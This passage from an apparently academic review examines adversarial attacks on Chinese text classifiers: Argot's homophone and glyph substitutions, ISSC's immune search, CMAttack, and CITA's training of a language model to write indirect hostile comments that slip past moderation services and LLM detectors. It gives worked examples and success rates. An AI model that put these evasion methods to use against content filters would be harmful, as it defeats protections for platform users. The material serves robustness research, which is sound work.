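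Argot sets k to the original label even in a targeted attack, so it looks for words that support that label rather than words that could support the target label. Liu and colleagues considered using the target label but found that its gradients were often too small to compare. This is probably because the classifier's confidence in the target label starts near zero, where a slight shift in one word barely affects it.

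The gradient ranking reflects the effect of a tiny shift in a word's vector, but replacing a word substitutes an entirely different vector. The deletion ranking measures the effect of a large change, though not the change Argot will make.

### Scoring a change

In an untargeted attack, the score of an altered text x′ is the fall in confidence in the original label y:

Lₙ = f_y(x) − f_y(x′)

Argot succeeds when the confidence in any other label exceeds the confidence in y.

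In a targeted attack, the score is the rise in confidence in the chosen label s:

Lₜ = f_s(x′) − f_s(x)

Argot then succeeds only when the confidence in s exceeds the confidence in every other label.

With two labels the scores are identical, because the confidences add up to 1 and one label gains whatever the other loses. With more labels they can rank changes differently. In an invented example, a classifier gives an article confidences of 0.60 for education, 0.20 for society and 0.10 for sports, and the attacker wants it labelled as sports. One change lowers education to 0.42 but raises only society, to 0.38. Another lowers education to 0.54 and raises sports to 0.18. The untargeted score is higher for the first change (0.18 against 0.06), while the targeted score is higher for the second (0.08 against 0).

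Neither score works if a service returns only a label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some companies offer such services, but they do not adapt the search to them. Other researchers have studied this problem, mostly without focusing on Chinese. *OASIS* (2026) is a recent example and cites *LimeAttack* (2024) and *ViWHard* (2025), which address the same problem.

### A worked example

A short hotel review shows how the steps fit together. All the confidences are invented. The review is 酒店干净，早餐好吃, "The hotel is clean and the breakfast is tasty." Segmentation gives four words:

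酒店 / 干净 / 早餐 / 好吃 ("hotel / clean / breakfast / tasty")

The classifier labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.92. Argot then deletes each word in turn:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 好吃 ("tasty") | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 干净 ("clean") | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 早餐 ("breakfast") | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 酒店 ("hotel") | 0.91 | 0.01 |

So far Argot has sent five queries, one for the original review and four for the shortened versions. Suppose it treats the top two words as important. In the first round it tries five changes on each of them:

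| Change | 好吃 becomes | Confidence | 干净 becomes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 美味 | 0.90 | 整洁 | 0.91 |
| Swapped characters | 吃好 | 0.84 | 净干 | 0.86 |
| Split character | 女子吃 | 0.71 | 干冫争 | 0.80 |
| Similar glyph | 妤吃 | 0.66 | 千净 | 0.77 |
| Homophone | 号吃 | 0.58 | 干静 | 0.74 |

These ten queries bring the total to 15. Every version is still positive, so Argot keeps the one with the highest score, 0.92 − 0.58 = 0.34. That version contains 号吃, where 号 (hào, "number") replaces 好 (hǎo, "good").

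The second round starts from 酒店干净，早餐号吃. Suppose that Argot leaves 号吃 alone and retries the five changes on 干净. The homophone 干静, with 静 (jìng, "quiet") in place of 净 (jìng, "clean"), now lowers the confidence to 0.44, and the other four versions stay above 0.50. The classifier labels the review negative, and Argot returns 酒店干静，早餐号吃.

The whole search took 20 queries and altered two of the eight characters, a perturbation rate of 25%. A Chinese reader would probably take both changes for typing errors. With white-box access, one gradient calculation would have replaced the four deletion queries.

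### What the ranking contributes

Ranking the words in this example took four queries and saved ten in the first round alone, because Argot did not try changing "hotel" and "breakfast". It is harder to tell whether ranking also makes an attack more successful, since new attacks usually change the search and the permitted substitutions together.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separated the two by running different searches with the same substitutions on English texts. Some of their searches go through the words once in a fixed order, keeping the best substitute for each word before moving to the next. A full greedy search instead tries every word in every round and keeps one change. Beam search works similarly but keeps several of the best texts, so a promising combination can survive even if its first change was not the best available. The following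 results are for a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning:

| Search | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Once through, random order | 72.3% | 279 |
| Once through, ranked by gradient | 77.6% | 189 |
| Once through, ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 |
| Full greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search with eight texts | 95.6% | 19,810 |

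Ranking by deletion nearly matched the full greedy search with about a tenth of the queries. Argot combines the two, using the ranking to narrow down the words and then searching greedily among them. In the hotel example, going through the ranked words once would have produced the same text with 15 queries instead of 20.

However, the advantage of a good order depends on the available substitutes. With two other sources of synonyms, ranking by deletion raised the success rate over random order only from 29.9% to 33.7% and from 53.9% to 54.3%. The gap was much larger in *TextBugger*, where changing randomly chosen words fooled the classifiers at most 2.7% of the time, while changing important words succeeded in 80% to 95% of cases. But the random attack in *TextBugger* altered only 10% of the words in each text, whereas the one tested by Yoo and colleagues could continue until it had tried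 every word. Ranking may therefore matter most when an attacker can make only a few changes, which is also when the text is easiest to read.

The same comparison casts doubt on the claim by Liu and colleagues that Argot ranks words more accurately by gradient than by deletion. In the experiments by Yoo and colleagues on the same reviews, ranking by gradient did much worse than ranking by deletion when the synonyms came from HowNet, and about equally well with the other two sources. A less accurate ranking could help explain why Argot's white-box attacks on word-based review classifiers needed more changes than its black-box attacks.

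### Why long texts cost more

The number of queries in a black-box attack is at most about

1 + n + 5mr

where n is the number of words in the text, m the number of important words, and r the number of rounds. The original text takes one query, the ranking takes n, and each round takes up to five for every important word.

In Argot's tests, reviews average 80 characters and news articles 1,000. If words average two characters, ranking them takes about 40 queries for a review and 500 for an article, before Argot tries any changes. With white-box access, one gradient calculation ranks all the words in either text.

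Long texts also need more changes. A perturbation rate of 10% means eight altered characters in the review but 100 in the article. If the number of important words and the number of rounds both grow in proportion to the length of the text, doubling the length quadruples the last part of the formula. Yoo and colleagues observed this quadratic growth in full greedy searches, but in searches that go through the ranked words only once, the number of queries grew in proportion to length. TextFooler, which searches in the second way, needed an average of 123 queries to attack a word-based CNN on movie reviews of 20 words and 3,367 on news articles of 885 words, according to Jin and colleagues. The articles were 44 times as long and took 27 times as many queries.

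Liu and colleagues report time instead of queries. The following table gives the average number of seconds per character, with the figures for news articles averaged over all 20 combinations of correct and chosen label:

| Texts and classifier | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, character-based CNN | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Reviews, word-based CNN | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| News articles, character-based CNN | 0.46 | 0.18 |
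| News articles, word-based CNN | 0.17 | 0.06 |

For the character-based CNN, a black-box attack would take about 22 seconds for a review of average length and nearly eight minutes for an average article. White-box access would shorten the attack on the article to about three minutes but save hardly any time on the review. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that deleting words one by one becomes slow in long texts.

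The times do not grow with the square of the length. For the word-based CNN, the black-box time per character was slightly lower for articles than for reviews. Argot probably limits the number of important words or rounds, or keeps more than one change per round in practice. The two experiments also differed in their aim and number of labels, so length is not the only possible cause of the differences in time.

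Against a commercial service, the number of queries may matter more than the time, because providers limit free use. *TextBugger* reduces the number with a step that Argot lacks. It first submits each sentence separately, then ranks words only in the sentences that receive the same label as the whole text.

### Test data and classifiers

For the untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues used their collection of 31,659 positive and negative reviews. They read all the reviews and removed those that were too short or ambiguously labeled. For the targeted attacks, they used five of the fourteen categories in THUNews, a collection of Chinese news articles: current affairs, education, finance, society and sports. Each category had 25,000 articles for training and 5,000 for testing. The reported success rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that they attacked 500 articles for each combination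 of correct and chosen label.

The review classifiers were the four CNNs and LSTMs compared earlier, and the news classifiers were the two types of CNN.

Zhang and colleagues do not state whether their success rates exclude reviews that the classifier had mislabelled before Argot changed them. The character-based CNN mislabelled 11% of unaltered reviews, and Argot's success rate against it was 93.73%. If the mislabelled reviews were counted as successes, the reported rates are slightly too high. In that case, excluding them would lower the rate against the CNN to about 93.0%.

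### Results on reviews

In the black-box attacks on reviews, Argot succeeded 93.73% to 99.73% of the time and changed 9% to 14% of the characters, or about seven to eleven in a review of average length.

The extended paper summarises these results as a success rate of "over 97.7%", which is the mean for the four classifiers ((93.73 + 98.31 + 99.73 + 99.05) / 4 = 97.705). The original paper says "in average", but Liu and colleagues omit those words, which makes the figure sound like a minimum. Against the character-based CNN, Argot failed on about 6% of the reviews, nearly three times the average failure rate.

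Much of this success came from combining the five kinds of change. Against the same CNN, Argot succeeded with 70.1% of the reviews using only pinyin substitutions and 80.1% using only similar glyphs. Liu and colleagues also found that the combination needed fewer changes per text. This makes sense because a word without a good homophone may have a good look-alike, and the classifier's response shows which works better.

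They also tested Argot with a limit on the perturbation rate, lowering the limit in steps from 45% to 15%. The success rate fell with each step but stayed fairly high. An attacker can therefore accept a lower success rate in exchange for texts with fewer changes.

Liu and colleagues report that longer texts were easier to make adversarial, perhaps because they offer more places to change. *TextBugger* found that length had little effect on the success of attacks on English classifiers, so the advantage of long texts may depend on the language, the classifier or the type of attack.

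### Results on news articles

Over all 40 black-box tests, 20 against each type of CNN, the targeted attacks had an average success rate of 98.73% and altered an average of 12.25% of the characters. The averages hide large differences between the categories. The following table shows the results for the character-based CNN, with the success rate first and the perturbation rate second:

| Correct label | To current affairs | To education | To finance | To society | To sports |
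|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current affairs | – | 100%, 16% | 99.0%, 22% | 100%, 10% | 99.0%, 23% |
| Education | 98.4%, 25% | – | 90.0%, 32% | 99.2%, 18% | 84.0%, 37% |
| Finance | 100%, 12% | 99.4%, 15% | – | 99.6%, 12% | 98.4%, 24% |
| Society | 100%, 15% | 99.8%, 15% | 99.8%, 22% | – | 99.4%, 21% |
| Sports | 99.0%, 17% | 99.2%, 16% | 96.6%, 28% | 99.6%, 15% | – |

Disguising education articles as sports was the hardest case and would have taken about 370 altered characters in an article of average length. Moving an article from current affairs to society would have taken only about 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar categories are easier to confuse, since current affairs and society overlap while education and sports have little in common.

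Similarity between two categories cannot explain the whole pattern, because it is the same in both directions. Disguising sports articles as education succeeded with 99.2% of the articles, at a change rate of 16%, compared with 37% for the reverse. Sports and finance were difficult targets from almost every starting category, and society was an easy one.

This is probably because Argot can only alter words already in the text. Damaging the words for schools and examinations makes an article look less like education, but it does not add the team names or match scores that would make it look like sports. Society is a broad category with few characteristic words, so the classifier may default to it when the evidence for other labels disappears. If this is right, a content filter's "acceptable" label should be a relatively easy target, since it covers nearly every subject.

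### Pre-trained language models

The CNN and LSTM classifiers learned their task from the reviews or news articles alone, apart from word vectors trained on Wikipedia. By the time of the extended paper, many developers were starting from models such as BERT, which had already learned from large amounts of general text, and training them further for a particular task. Liu and colleagues ran black-box attacks on five such models:

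| Model | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Attack success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.71% | 81.47% | 37% |
| BERT-wwm | 94.55% | 81.16% | 32% |
| BERT-wwm-ext | 94.81% | 80.08% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-wwm-ext | 94.73% | 78.10% | 39% |
| ChineseBERT | 94.87% | 76.99% | 39% |

The second and third models are versions of BERT trained to fill in whole missing words instead of single characters, and the third was trained on more text. RoBERTa is a variant with a revised training procedure, and ChineseBERT also takes each character's pronunciation and shape as input.

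These models resisted the attack better than the CNNs and LSTMs did, and by more than the slight margin Liu and colleagues describe. The attack's average failure rate rose from about 2% to about 20%, and successful attacks had to change an average of 36% of the characters, compared with 11% for the earlier classifiers. In an 80-character review, that is about 29 characters instead of nine. This comparison assumes that both experiments used the same reviews, which the paper does not state.

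A perturbation rate this high also weakens the claim that the results are adversarial texts, because readers must recover the meaning with more than a third of the characters altered. BERT probably resists the attack partly because it was trained to fill in missing words. Such a model can use the rest of the sentence to compensate for one damaged word, but this gets harder as more words are damaged.

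ChineseBERT was the hardest model to fool, as expected, because its input includes the sound and shape of characters. But its advantage over RoBERTa was only about one percentage point at the same perturbation rate, so most of the improvement over the CNNs and LSTMs seems to come from pre-training in general.

Liu, Cai and Qi obtained a higher success rate with a different attack on a BERT classifier of shopping reviews. They combined synonyms, words suggested by a language model, homophones and look-alike characters. In a test with 500 reviews, not counting those that BERT had already mislabelled, the attack succeeded 96.00% of the time and altered 41.05% of the text. When they required the altered text to remain similar to the original, as measured by a language model, these figures fell to 87.50% and 31.74%. Their classifier was less accurate on unaltered reviews, at 89.80%, which may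 have made it easier to fool. The two studies also used different substitutions, so their success rates are not directly comparable. In both, however, a successful attack on BERT typically changed about a third of the text or more.

These classifiers are all older models, such as BERT (2018) and ChineseBERT (2021). Neither study tested a large language model prompted to judge a text.

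## Later generators: language models, evolutionary search and trained rewriters

Argot takes its substitutes from fixed rules and lists, without considering the rest of the sentence, and keeps only one altered text after each round. Some later researchers used a language model to propose substitutes that fit the context, some developed many altered texts at once, and some did both. CITA, published in 2026, trains a language model to write new hostile comments and then disguises those, instead of starting from existing sentences.

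### Substitutes from a language model

BERT can suggest whole replacement words for attacks on English text, but its Chinese versions can suggest only single characters, and changing one character often breaks a word. *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* avoids this problem with a language model whose smallest unit is a "piece", a frequent sequence of characters that a program finds without first dividing the text into words. Of the 60,000 pieces in the model's vocabulary, about 9% are single characters and 44% have two characters, while the longest are whole phrases such as 证券投资基金 ("securities investment fund"). For 今天 ("today"), the model can therefore suggest the synonym 今日, the longer 今天的 ("today's") or the shorter 今 ("now").

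The search uses placeholders to rank the pieces, then goes through them once in that order. For each piece, it tries the model's 12 best suggestions and keeps the one that does the most damage. It stops when the label changes.

The researchers attacked BERT classifiers with 200 texts from each of four datasets. Two of these, Sogou and Iflytek, sort texts by subject or type, Weibo sorts posts by emotion, and Law34 sorts court cases by kind of decision. For comparison, they ran the same attack with single characters suggested by an ordinary Chinese BERT, and with words that have similar vectors. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy before and after each attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack:

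| Dataset (labels) | Before | Characters replaced | Words replaced | Pieces replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iflytek (119) | 60.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Weibo (8) | 92.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Sogou (12) | 93.5% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 18.5% |
| Law34 (34) | 93.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 12.0% |

Replacing pieces was the least successful method on every dataset, but it still changed the label of between 62% and 87% of the texts that BERT had labelled correctly. Human judges rated its texts 0.2 to 0.4 points higher for fluency, on a scale of 1 to 5, than those with replaced characters. The paper argues that fluency matters more than the success rate, because an attacker can always raise the success rate by trying more suggestions, although this makes the sentences stranger.

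However, a fluent sentence gives the reader nothing to correct, so the reader may not notice a change of meaning. In one court record, the attack replaced 打伤 ("beat and injured") with 重伤 ("seriously injured"), and the classifier changed its label from intentional injury to drunk driving. The new label is absurd, but the altered record also describes a more serious injury than the original, and its next sentence still calls the injury minor. The paper accepts substitutes unrelated to the original word as long as the correct label stays the same, which is a weaker condition than keeping the original meaning.

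### Searching with many texts at once

A genetic search is less likely than Argot's greedy search to miss changes that work only in combination, because it keeps a population of altered texts. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the program scores every text, selects the better ones, recombines parts of them, makes a few random changes, and starts again with the new population. In the hotel review used earlier, one text might contain 号吃 and another 干静. Recombining them could produce a text with both changes, even if the classifier had labelled both parents correctly.

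ISSC, the attack that finds substitutes with a combined code for sound and shape, uses a search modelled on the immune system. Wang and colleagues, who developed it, call each altered text an antibody. The search starts with 40 copies of the original, each with one randomly chosen word replaced, and scores every copy x′ as follows:

S(x′) = 1 − f_y(x′) − λρ(x′)

A text scores higher when the classifier is less confident in the correct label. The last term penalizes texts that resemble the rest of the population. ρ(x′) is the share of the 40 texts that differ from x′ in at most three words, counting x′ itself, and λ, set to 0.5 in the experiments, is the weight of the penalty.

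Suppose one text lowers the confidence to 0.60 but has ten near-copies in the population, including itself. Its score is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.275. A second text lowers the confidence only to 0.65 but has just two near-copies, including itself, so it scores 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325 and ranks higher. The penalty keeps the population from filling up with versions of one promising text. It doesn't affect the ranking at the start, when any two texts differ in at most two words, so ρ is 1 for all of them. It begins to matter once the texts have changed more.

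In each round, ISSC makes several copies of every text in the better half of the population, changes a random word in most of the copies, and keeps the best copy of each. An ordinary immune search would replace the worse half with fresh random texts. Wang and colleagues found this wasteful in later rounds, because a fresh text has only one altered word and rarely fools the classifier. In a step they call vaccination, ISSC instead gives each word in the worse half an even chance of being replaced by the corresponding word from the best text found so far. Removing this step lowered the success rate by about one percentage point or less, but raised the average number of queries needed against a BERT news classifier from 7,334 to 9,621.

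They tested ISSC on five datasets: news articles in seven categories, three collections of reviews, and OCNLI, in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The targets were CNN and LSTM classifiers and four pre-trained models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT), although the CNN and LSTM appeared in only two of the datasets. Wang and colleagues attacked up to 500 texts from each dataset and compared ISSC with five other attacks. Argot and the combined attack from *Expanding Scope* use features of Chinese characters. The other three come from English research: BERT-Attack, whose substitutes come from a language model, a genetic search, and a particle swarm, in which many candidate texts move towards the best one found. These are the averages over all 24 combinations of dataset and classifier:

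| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|
| ISSC | 97.27% | 12.29% |
| *Expanding Scope* | 95.01% | 17.93% |
| Argot | 94.68% | 14.88% |
| Particle swarm | 89.85% | 27.01% |
| Genetic search | 74.64% | 21.79% |
| BERT-Attack | 69.07% | 19.21% |

ISSC's lead over Argot is small, and nearly a third of it comes from the LSTM news classifier alone, which ISSC fooled 93.00% of the time and Argot 74.04%. Argot altered fewer characters on OCNLI. The two other population searches did worse than Argot, so keeping many candidate texts does not in itself make an attack stronger. Both took their substitutes from sources that were developed for English attacks and don't account for how Chinese characters sound or look.

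To isolate the effect of the search, Wang and colleagues combined ISSC's substitutes with different searches and attacked BERT:

| Search, with the same substitutes | News: success, characters altered | Reviews: success, characters altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 87.88%, 22.28% | 88.27%, 23.23% |
| Particle swarm | 87.01%, 18.10% | 89.55%, 17.30% |
| Immune search | 93.51%, 13.85% | 96.16%, 13.36% |

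The immune search succeeded more often than the deletion ranking and altered about 40% fewer characters. Argot scored 89.39% and 90.41% on the same two datasets, slightly more than ISSC's substitutes achieved with the deletion ranking. ISSC's advantage over Argot on BERT therefore seems to come from the search rather than from the sound-shape code.

ISSC needed an average of 4,325 queries per news article to attack the CNN and 5,836 to attack the LSTM, even though the articles averaged only 116 characters. Wang and colleagues do not give query counts for Argot. An attacker who cannot send that many queries would have to rely on transfer, which worked much less well. Review texts prepared against DistilBERT, which ISSC fooled 98.73% of the time, lowered the accuracy of five other classifiers by only 11 to 21 percentage points, though this was a larger drop than any of the four comparison attacks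 produced. Targeted attacks were also harder. ISSC moved news articles into a chosen category 80.89% of the time for one target label and 78.81% for another, and it had to change nearly a quarter of the characters.

In *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems*, Huang and Chen (2024) used a particle swarm to explore longer chains of substitution. Their program links words by translation, pronunciation, appearance and abbreviation, so a substitute can be several steps from the original. For example, 幼稚 ("naive") leads to the English word *naive*, which sounds roughly like 拿衣服 (ná yīfu, "take clothes"). A reader has to reverse both steps, and Huang and Chen expect context to help, much as it helps people fill in a missing word.

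To keep the chains short, they divide the effect on the classifier by the total number of steps L:

score(x′) = (1 − f_y(x′)) / L

As written, this formula can score a text that fails to fool the classifier above one that succeeds. Suppose the classifier has two labels. A one-step change that leaves its confidence in the correct label at 0.55 scores 0.45, while a two-step change that lowers that confidence to 0.30 scores only 0.35, although only the second change fools the classifier. Huang and Chen report that their attack also worked on large language models and that people understood the results well.

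### Combining sound, shape and meaning

*Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CMAttack, an attack that draws its replacements from homophones, similar-looking characters and a language model's suggestions. To choose which words to change, CMAttack hides a word, has a language model predict what could stand there, and measures how widely the predictions vary. It then ranks the words by combining this variation, which it treats as the position's sensitivity, with the classifier's confidence.

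One of CMAttack's changes replaces a character with a homophone and adds the end of the syllable in pinyin, so 交通方便 ("convenient transport") becomes 交通放ang便. The letters draw the reader's attention to the sound, and they rarely appear in that position in the classifier's training data.

The researchers attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on shopping reviews, hotel reviews, spam text messages and short news items from THUNews. They compared CMAttack with CWordAttacker, the 2020 attack that uses pinyin and traditional characters, and with two later Chinese attacks. Success here means the share of correctly classified texts whose label the attack changed, which can be calculated from the paper's reported accuracies before and after the attack.

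| Texts | CMAttack on BERT | Best earlier attack on BERT | CMAttack on RoBERTa | Best earlier attack on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | 63.7% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Hotel reviews | 65.8% | 64.3% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
| Spam messages | 34.6% | 32.3% | 33.2% | 30.7% |
| News items | 44.2% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 40.0% |

In every case, CMAttack beat the best earlier attack, ZH-Deceiver, by 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points. CWordAttacker scored only 16.0% to 36.2%. CMAttack altered 15% to 18% of the text, about as much as the other attacks.

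Replacing the new word-ranking method with a simpler one lowered the success rates on BERT by only 1.8 to 3.5 points. The variety of substitutes mattered far more, as it did for Argot. With homophones alone, the attack succeeded on 34.1% of the shopping reviews. Adding the Latin letters raised this only to 35.3% but lowered the share of altered text from 17.5% to 14.5%.

Spam detection is the closest of the four tasks to content filtering, and it was the hardest to attack. This may be partly because the messages averaged only about six words, which left few words to change. But the news items were almost as short, and the attack succeeded more often on them. The news task also has ten labels instead of two, so the classifier has more ways to be wrong.

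*AdaptiveWordBug* (2026) focuses on the ranking step. It combines several word-scoring methods, and the attacker can add or remove methods to suit the target. It outperformed the attacks it was compared with on Chinese BERT and ChatGPT.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The success rates of ISSC (97%) and CMAttack (at most 66%) can't be compared directly, because the same attack can score very differently in different papers. Wang and colleagues found that the *Expanding Scope* attack fooled a BERT classifier of hotel reviews 97.04% of the time. The CMAttack paper reports 62.3% for what appears to be the same attack, under the name Liu-Composite, also against BERT on hotel reviews. Argot's results vary too. Liu and colleagues reported a success rate of 81.47% against BERT with 37% of the characters altered, while in the ISSC experiments Argot fooled BERT 90% to 97% of the time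 on three sets of reviews and altered between 10% and 27% of the characters. These gaps are many times larger than the one to three points by which each new attack reportedly beats the previous best.

The differences probably have several causes. Researchers choose how many words an attack may change, how many substitutes it may try, and whether the altered text must pass a similarity check. The texts also differ in length, and the classifiers have different numbers of labels. When researchers rebuild a competitor's attack, their version may also differ from the original.

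The measures of success also differ between papers. Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm*, report that their attack lowered the accuracy of three classifiers by at least 63.84 percentage points. CMAttack lowered BERT's accuracy on shopping reviews from 93.7% to 34.0%. This is a fall of 59.7 points but a success rate of 63.7%, because the success rate excludes reviews that BERT had already mislabelled. Perturbation rates are also hard to compare, because the sentence-piece paper counts altered pieces, words or characters depending on the method, and one piece can contain several characters.

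Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs all the attacks under the same conditions. In *中文对抗攻击下的ChatGPT鲁棒性评估*, 张云婷 (Zhang Yunting) and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's robustness against nine Chinese attacks that rank words by importance. The most successful attack fooled ChatGPT more than 40% of the time. On the team's own scale, ChatGPT's robustness was nearly 20% higher than that of a Chinese BERT. The nine attacks may rank differently against another target.

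### CITA: writing hostile text instead of altering it

The attacks described so far all keep the original sentence and change parts of it. A hostile comment can also get past a filter by being indirect, for example through sarcasm or an insinuation about a group, without containing any word that the filter associates with abuse. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built CITA to test filters against altered wording and indirect hostility together. They present it as a tool for evaluating detectors and producing training data for them, and they acknowledge that the method could be misused.

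CITA works in three stages:

1. **Learning to write hostile replies.** Kang and colleagues took abusive posts from five public Chinese datasets and had a language model invent a discussion in which each post could have appeared. They then trained another model, Qwen3-8B, to write such replies.
2. **Making the replies indirect.** The model practised by trial and error. Its training rewarded replies that one detector accepted and that a judge still considered hostile, indirect and natural.
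3. **Disguising the surface.** Four smaller models rewrote the replies, each with one kind of change: homophones, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji. The training examples came from CNTP, the dataset of disguised abusive sentences.

The judge in the second stage prevents the model from getting past the detector simply by writing replies that aren't hostile. When Kang and colleagues trained the model only to get past the detector, just 9.6% of its replies were hostile. Most of the rest were harmless, irrelevant or meaningless, so the detector was right to accept them. When the judge's reward was added, 77.5% were hostile. Deleting 不 ("not") from a negative review likewise gets a different result from a classifier by changing what the review means.

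GPT-4o-mini was both the detector and the judge during training. Kang and colleagues then tested the results on seven other detectors that were not used for the rewards: the moderation services of Tencent and Baidu, and the language models Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B. Testing on other detectors matters because a generator can learn the peculiarities of the one it trains against. Qwen3-8B was not fully independent, since the generator was trained from it, but it still missed fewer texts than most of the others.

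Another judge, also separate from the training, decided which texts counted as hostile, and people checked them. The test used 1,361 discussions that the generator had not seen in training. It produced 725 hostile replies to them after the first stage and 1,055 after the second. The success rate is a detector's false negative rate, meaning the share of these hostile texts that it labelled safe. For Argot and ISSC, the success rate instead measures how often an alteration turns a correct label into a wrong one. CITA's replies have no earlier version that the detector caught, so its rate includes texts that the detector would have missed even if the attacker had not tried to evade it.

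### What indirect wording and disguise each contributed

To provide a baseline, Kang and colleagues gave the detectors hostile texts from the five public datasets as well. The first column of figures in this table is the range over those datasets:

| Detector | Public datasets | Hostile replies | Made indirect | Disguised as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 64.3–88.7% | 84.14% | 90.33% | 91.78% |
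| Baidu | 74.7–90.2% | 83.72% | 90.05% | 91.16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.5–68.2% | 70.90% | 79.15% | 78.65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7–61.6% | 55.86% | 67.49% | 68.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.2–55.4% | 55.17% | 64.93% | 67.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3–43.1% | 32.55% | 44.80% | 46.66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3–31.8% | 34.21% | 41.80% | 41.61% |
| Average | 52.1–59.6% | 59.51% | 68.36% | 69.48% |

Indirect wording raised the average miss rate by 8.85 percentage points, and the disguise added only 1.12. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 even missed slightly fewer texts with the disguise than without it. Kang and colleagues also conclude that indirect wording had the larger effect, and they describe the disguise as an additional stress test.

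The average effect is small, but it varies among the four kinds of change. On the four detectors for which Kang and colleagues give separate results (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B), the average miss rate was 64.1% for undisguised texts. It rose to 68.1% with homophones, stayed close to 65% with swapped or traditional characters, and fell to 63.6% with emoji. The effect of homophones was largest on Qwen3-8B, whose miss rate rose from 44.8% to 53.0%.

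Poorly disguised text can be easier to detect than the original. In another test, Kang and colleagues replaced their trained rewriters with an untrained model that received only instructions. GPT, Claude and Qwen3-8B missed an average of 45.4% of the rewritten replies, compared with 59.1% of the undisguised ones. Kang and colleagues suggest that the untrained model applied the changes inconsistently or altered the meaning. Odd-looking words may also have drawn the detectors' attention to comments they would otherwise have accepted.

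These results do not show that character changes are harmless in general. CITA disguised replies only after its second stage had removed most of the openly abusive words, so there was little left to hide. Disguising the more direct replies from the first stage would have shown how much the changes contribute when a comment contains such words, but Kang and colleagues did not do this. Their rewriters also received no feedback from the detectors being tested, whereas Argot and ISSC use the classifier's confidence to select the changes that work.

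The type of comment affected detection more than the disguise did. Replies based on sarcastic posts were the hardest to detect. GPT-5.4 missed 60.5% of them after the first stage and 82.7% after the second, compared with 44.4% and 51.5% of replies based on direct attacks. Larger detectors were not reliably better. Among four sizes of Qwen3, the second-largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the most disguised texts (65.1%), while the largest, with 32 billion, missed 51.0%.

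### How much of the miss rate is due to the attack

Tencent and Baidu had the highest miss rates on CITA's final texts, labelling 91.78% and 91.16% of them safe, but they also missed most of the ordinary hostile texts. Their miss rates on the five public datasets ranged from 64% to 90%, averaging 80.5% for Tencent and 82.7% for Baidu. CITA therefore raised the miss rate by about 11 points for Tencent and 8 for Baidu. It raised the rate more for every other detector, by up to 21 points for Gemini.

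Percentage points understate the change for the two services, because their miss rates had little room to rise. Tencent caught about 19% of the hostile texts in the public datasets and 8% of CITA's, while Baidu caught 17% and 9%. CITA cut the share caught by about half for Baidu and by more than half for Tencent. However, both services already missed more than 80% of the hostile texts in the public datasets.

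Some of these failures may also occur because researchers and commercial services disagree about what to block. The public datasets label some stereotypes and rude remarks as toxic, while a commercial service may deliberately allow them. The test also made CITA's indirect replies harder to judge, because the detectors received each reply without the discussion it answered. A sarcastic remark can look harmless on its own, but a platform could give its filter the preceding comments. The success rate covers only hostile texts, so it does not show whether DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, which missed the fewest, also flagged more acceptable comments than the other detectors.

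## Can people still read the altered texts?

Psychologists who study reading have found that people cope well with wrong characters but read more slowly. Developers of attacks and benchmarks have also tested readers, but mostly under conditions that make the texts easier to understand than they would be online.

### How people read wrong characters

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*, tracked the eyes of 32 students at Tianjin Normal University as they read 64 sentences of about 20 characters each. Every sentence contained a two-character word such as 项链 (xiàngliàn, "necklace"), which appeared either correctly or with one of three errors in its first character:

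- a missing stroke, which left a shape that is not a real character
- a look-alike with a different sound, such as 顶 (dǐng, "top")
- a homophone with a different shape, such as 像 (xiàng, "resemble")

Each student saw only one version of each sentence. The researchers didn't mention the errors beforehand, and they mixed in 64 other sentences so that the students would not expect errors.

The students answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly, but the errors slowed their reading. Homophones were the most disruptive, both on the first pass over a word and in the total time spent on it. Missing strokes and look-alikes were equally disruptive at first, but look-alikes were more disruptive later.

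This qualifies the assumption behind Argot that a wrong character with the right sound hardly disturbs native readers. The Tianjin students understood the sentences, but a matching sound did not make an error easy to overlook. The researchers conclude that shape matters more than sound in recognising Chinese words. Researchers still disagree about how early sound plays a part, if at all, according to *Parafoveal Processing in Chinese Sentence Reading*. Sound may mainly help readers who have already noticed that something is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Feng and co-authors, which the Tianjin researchers discuss, homophones were easier for readers than other wrong characters only at a later stage of reading.

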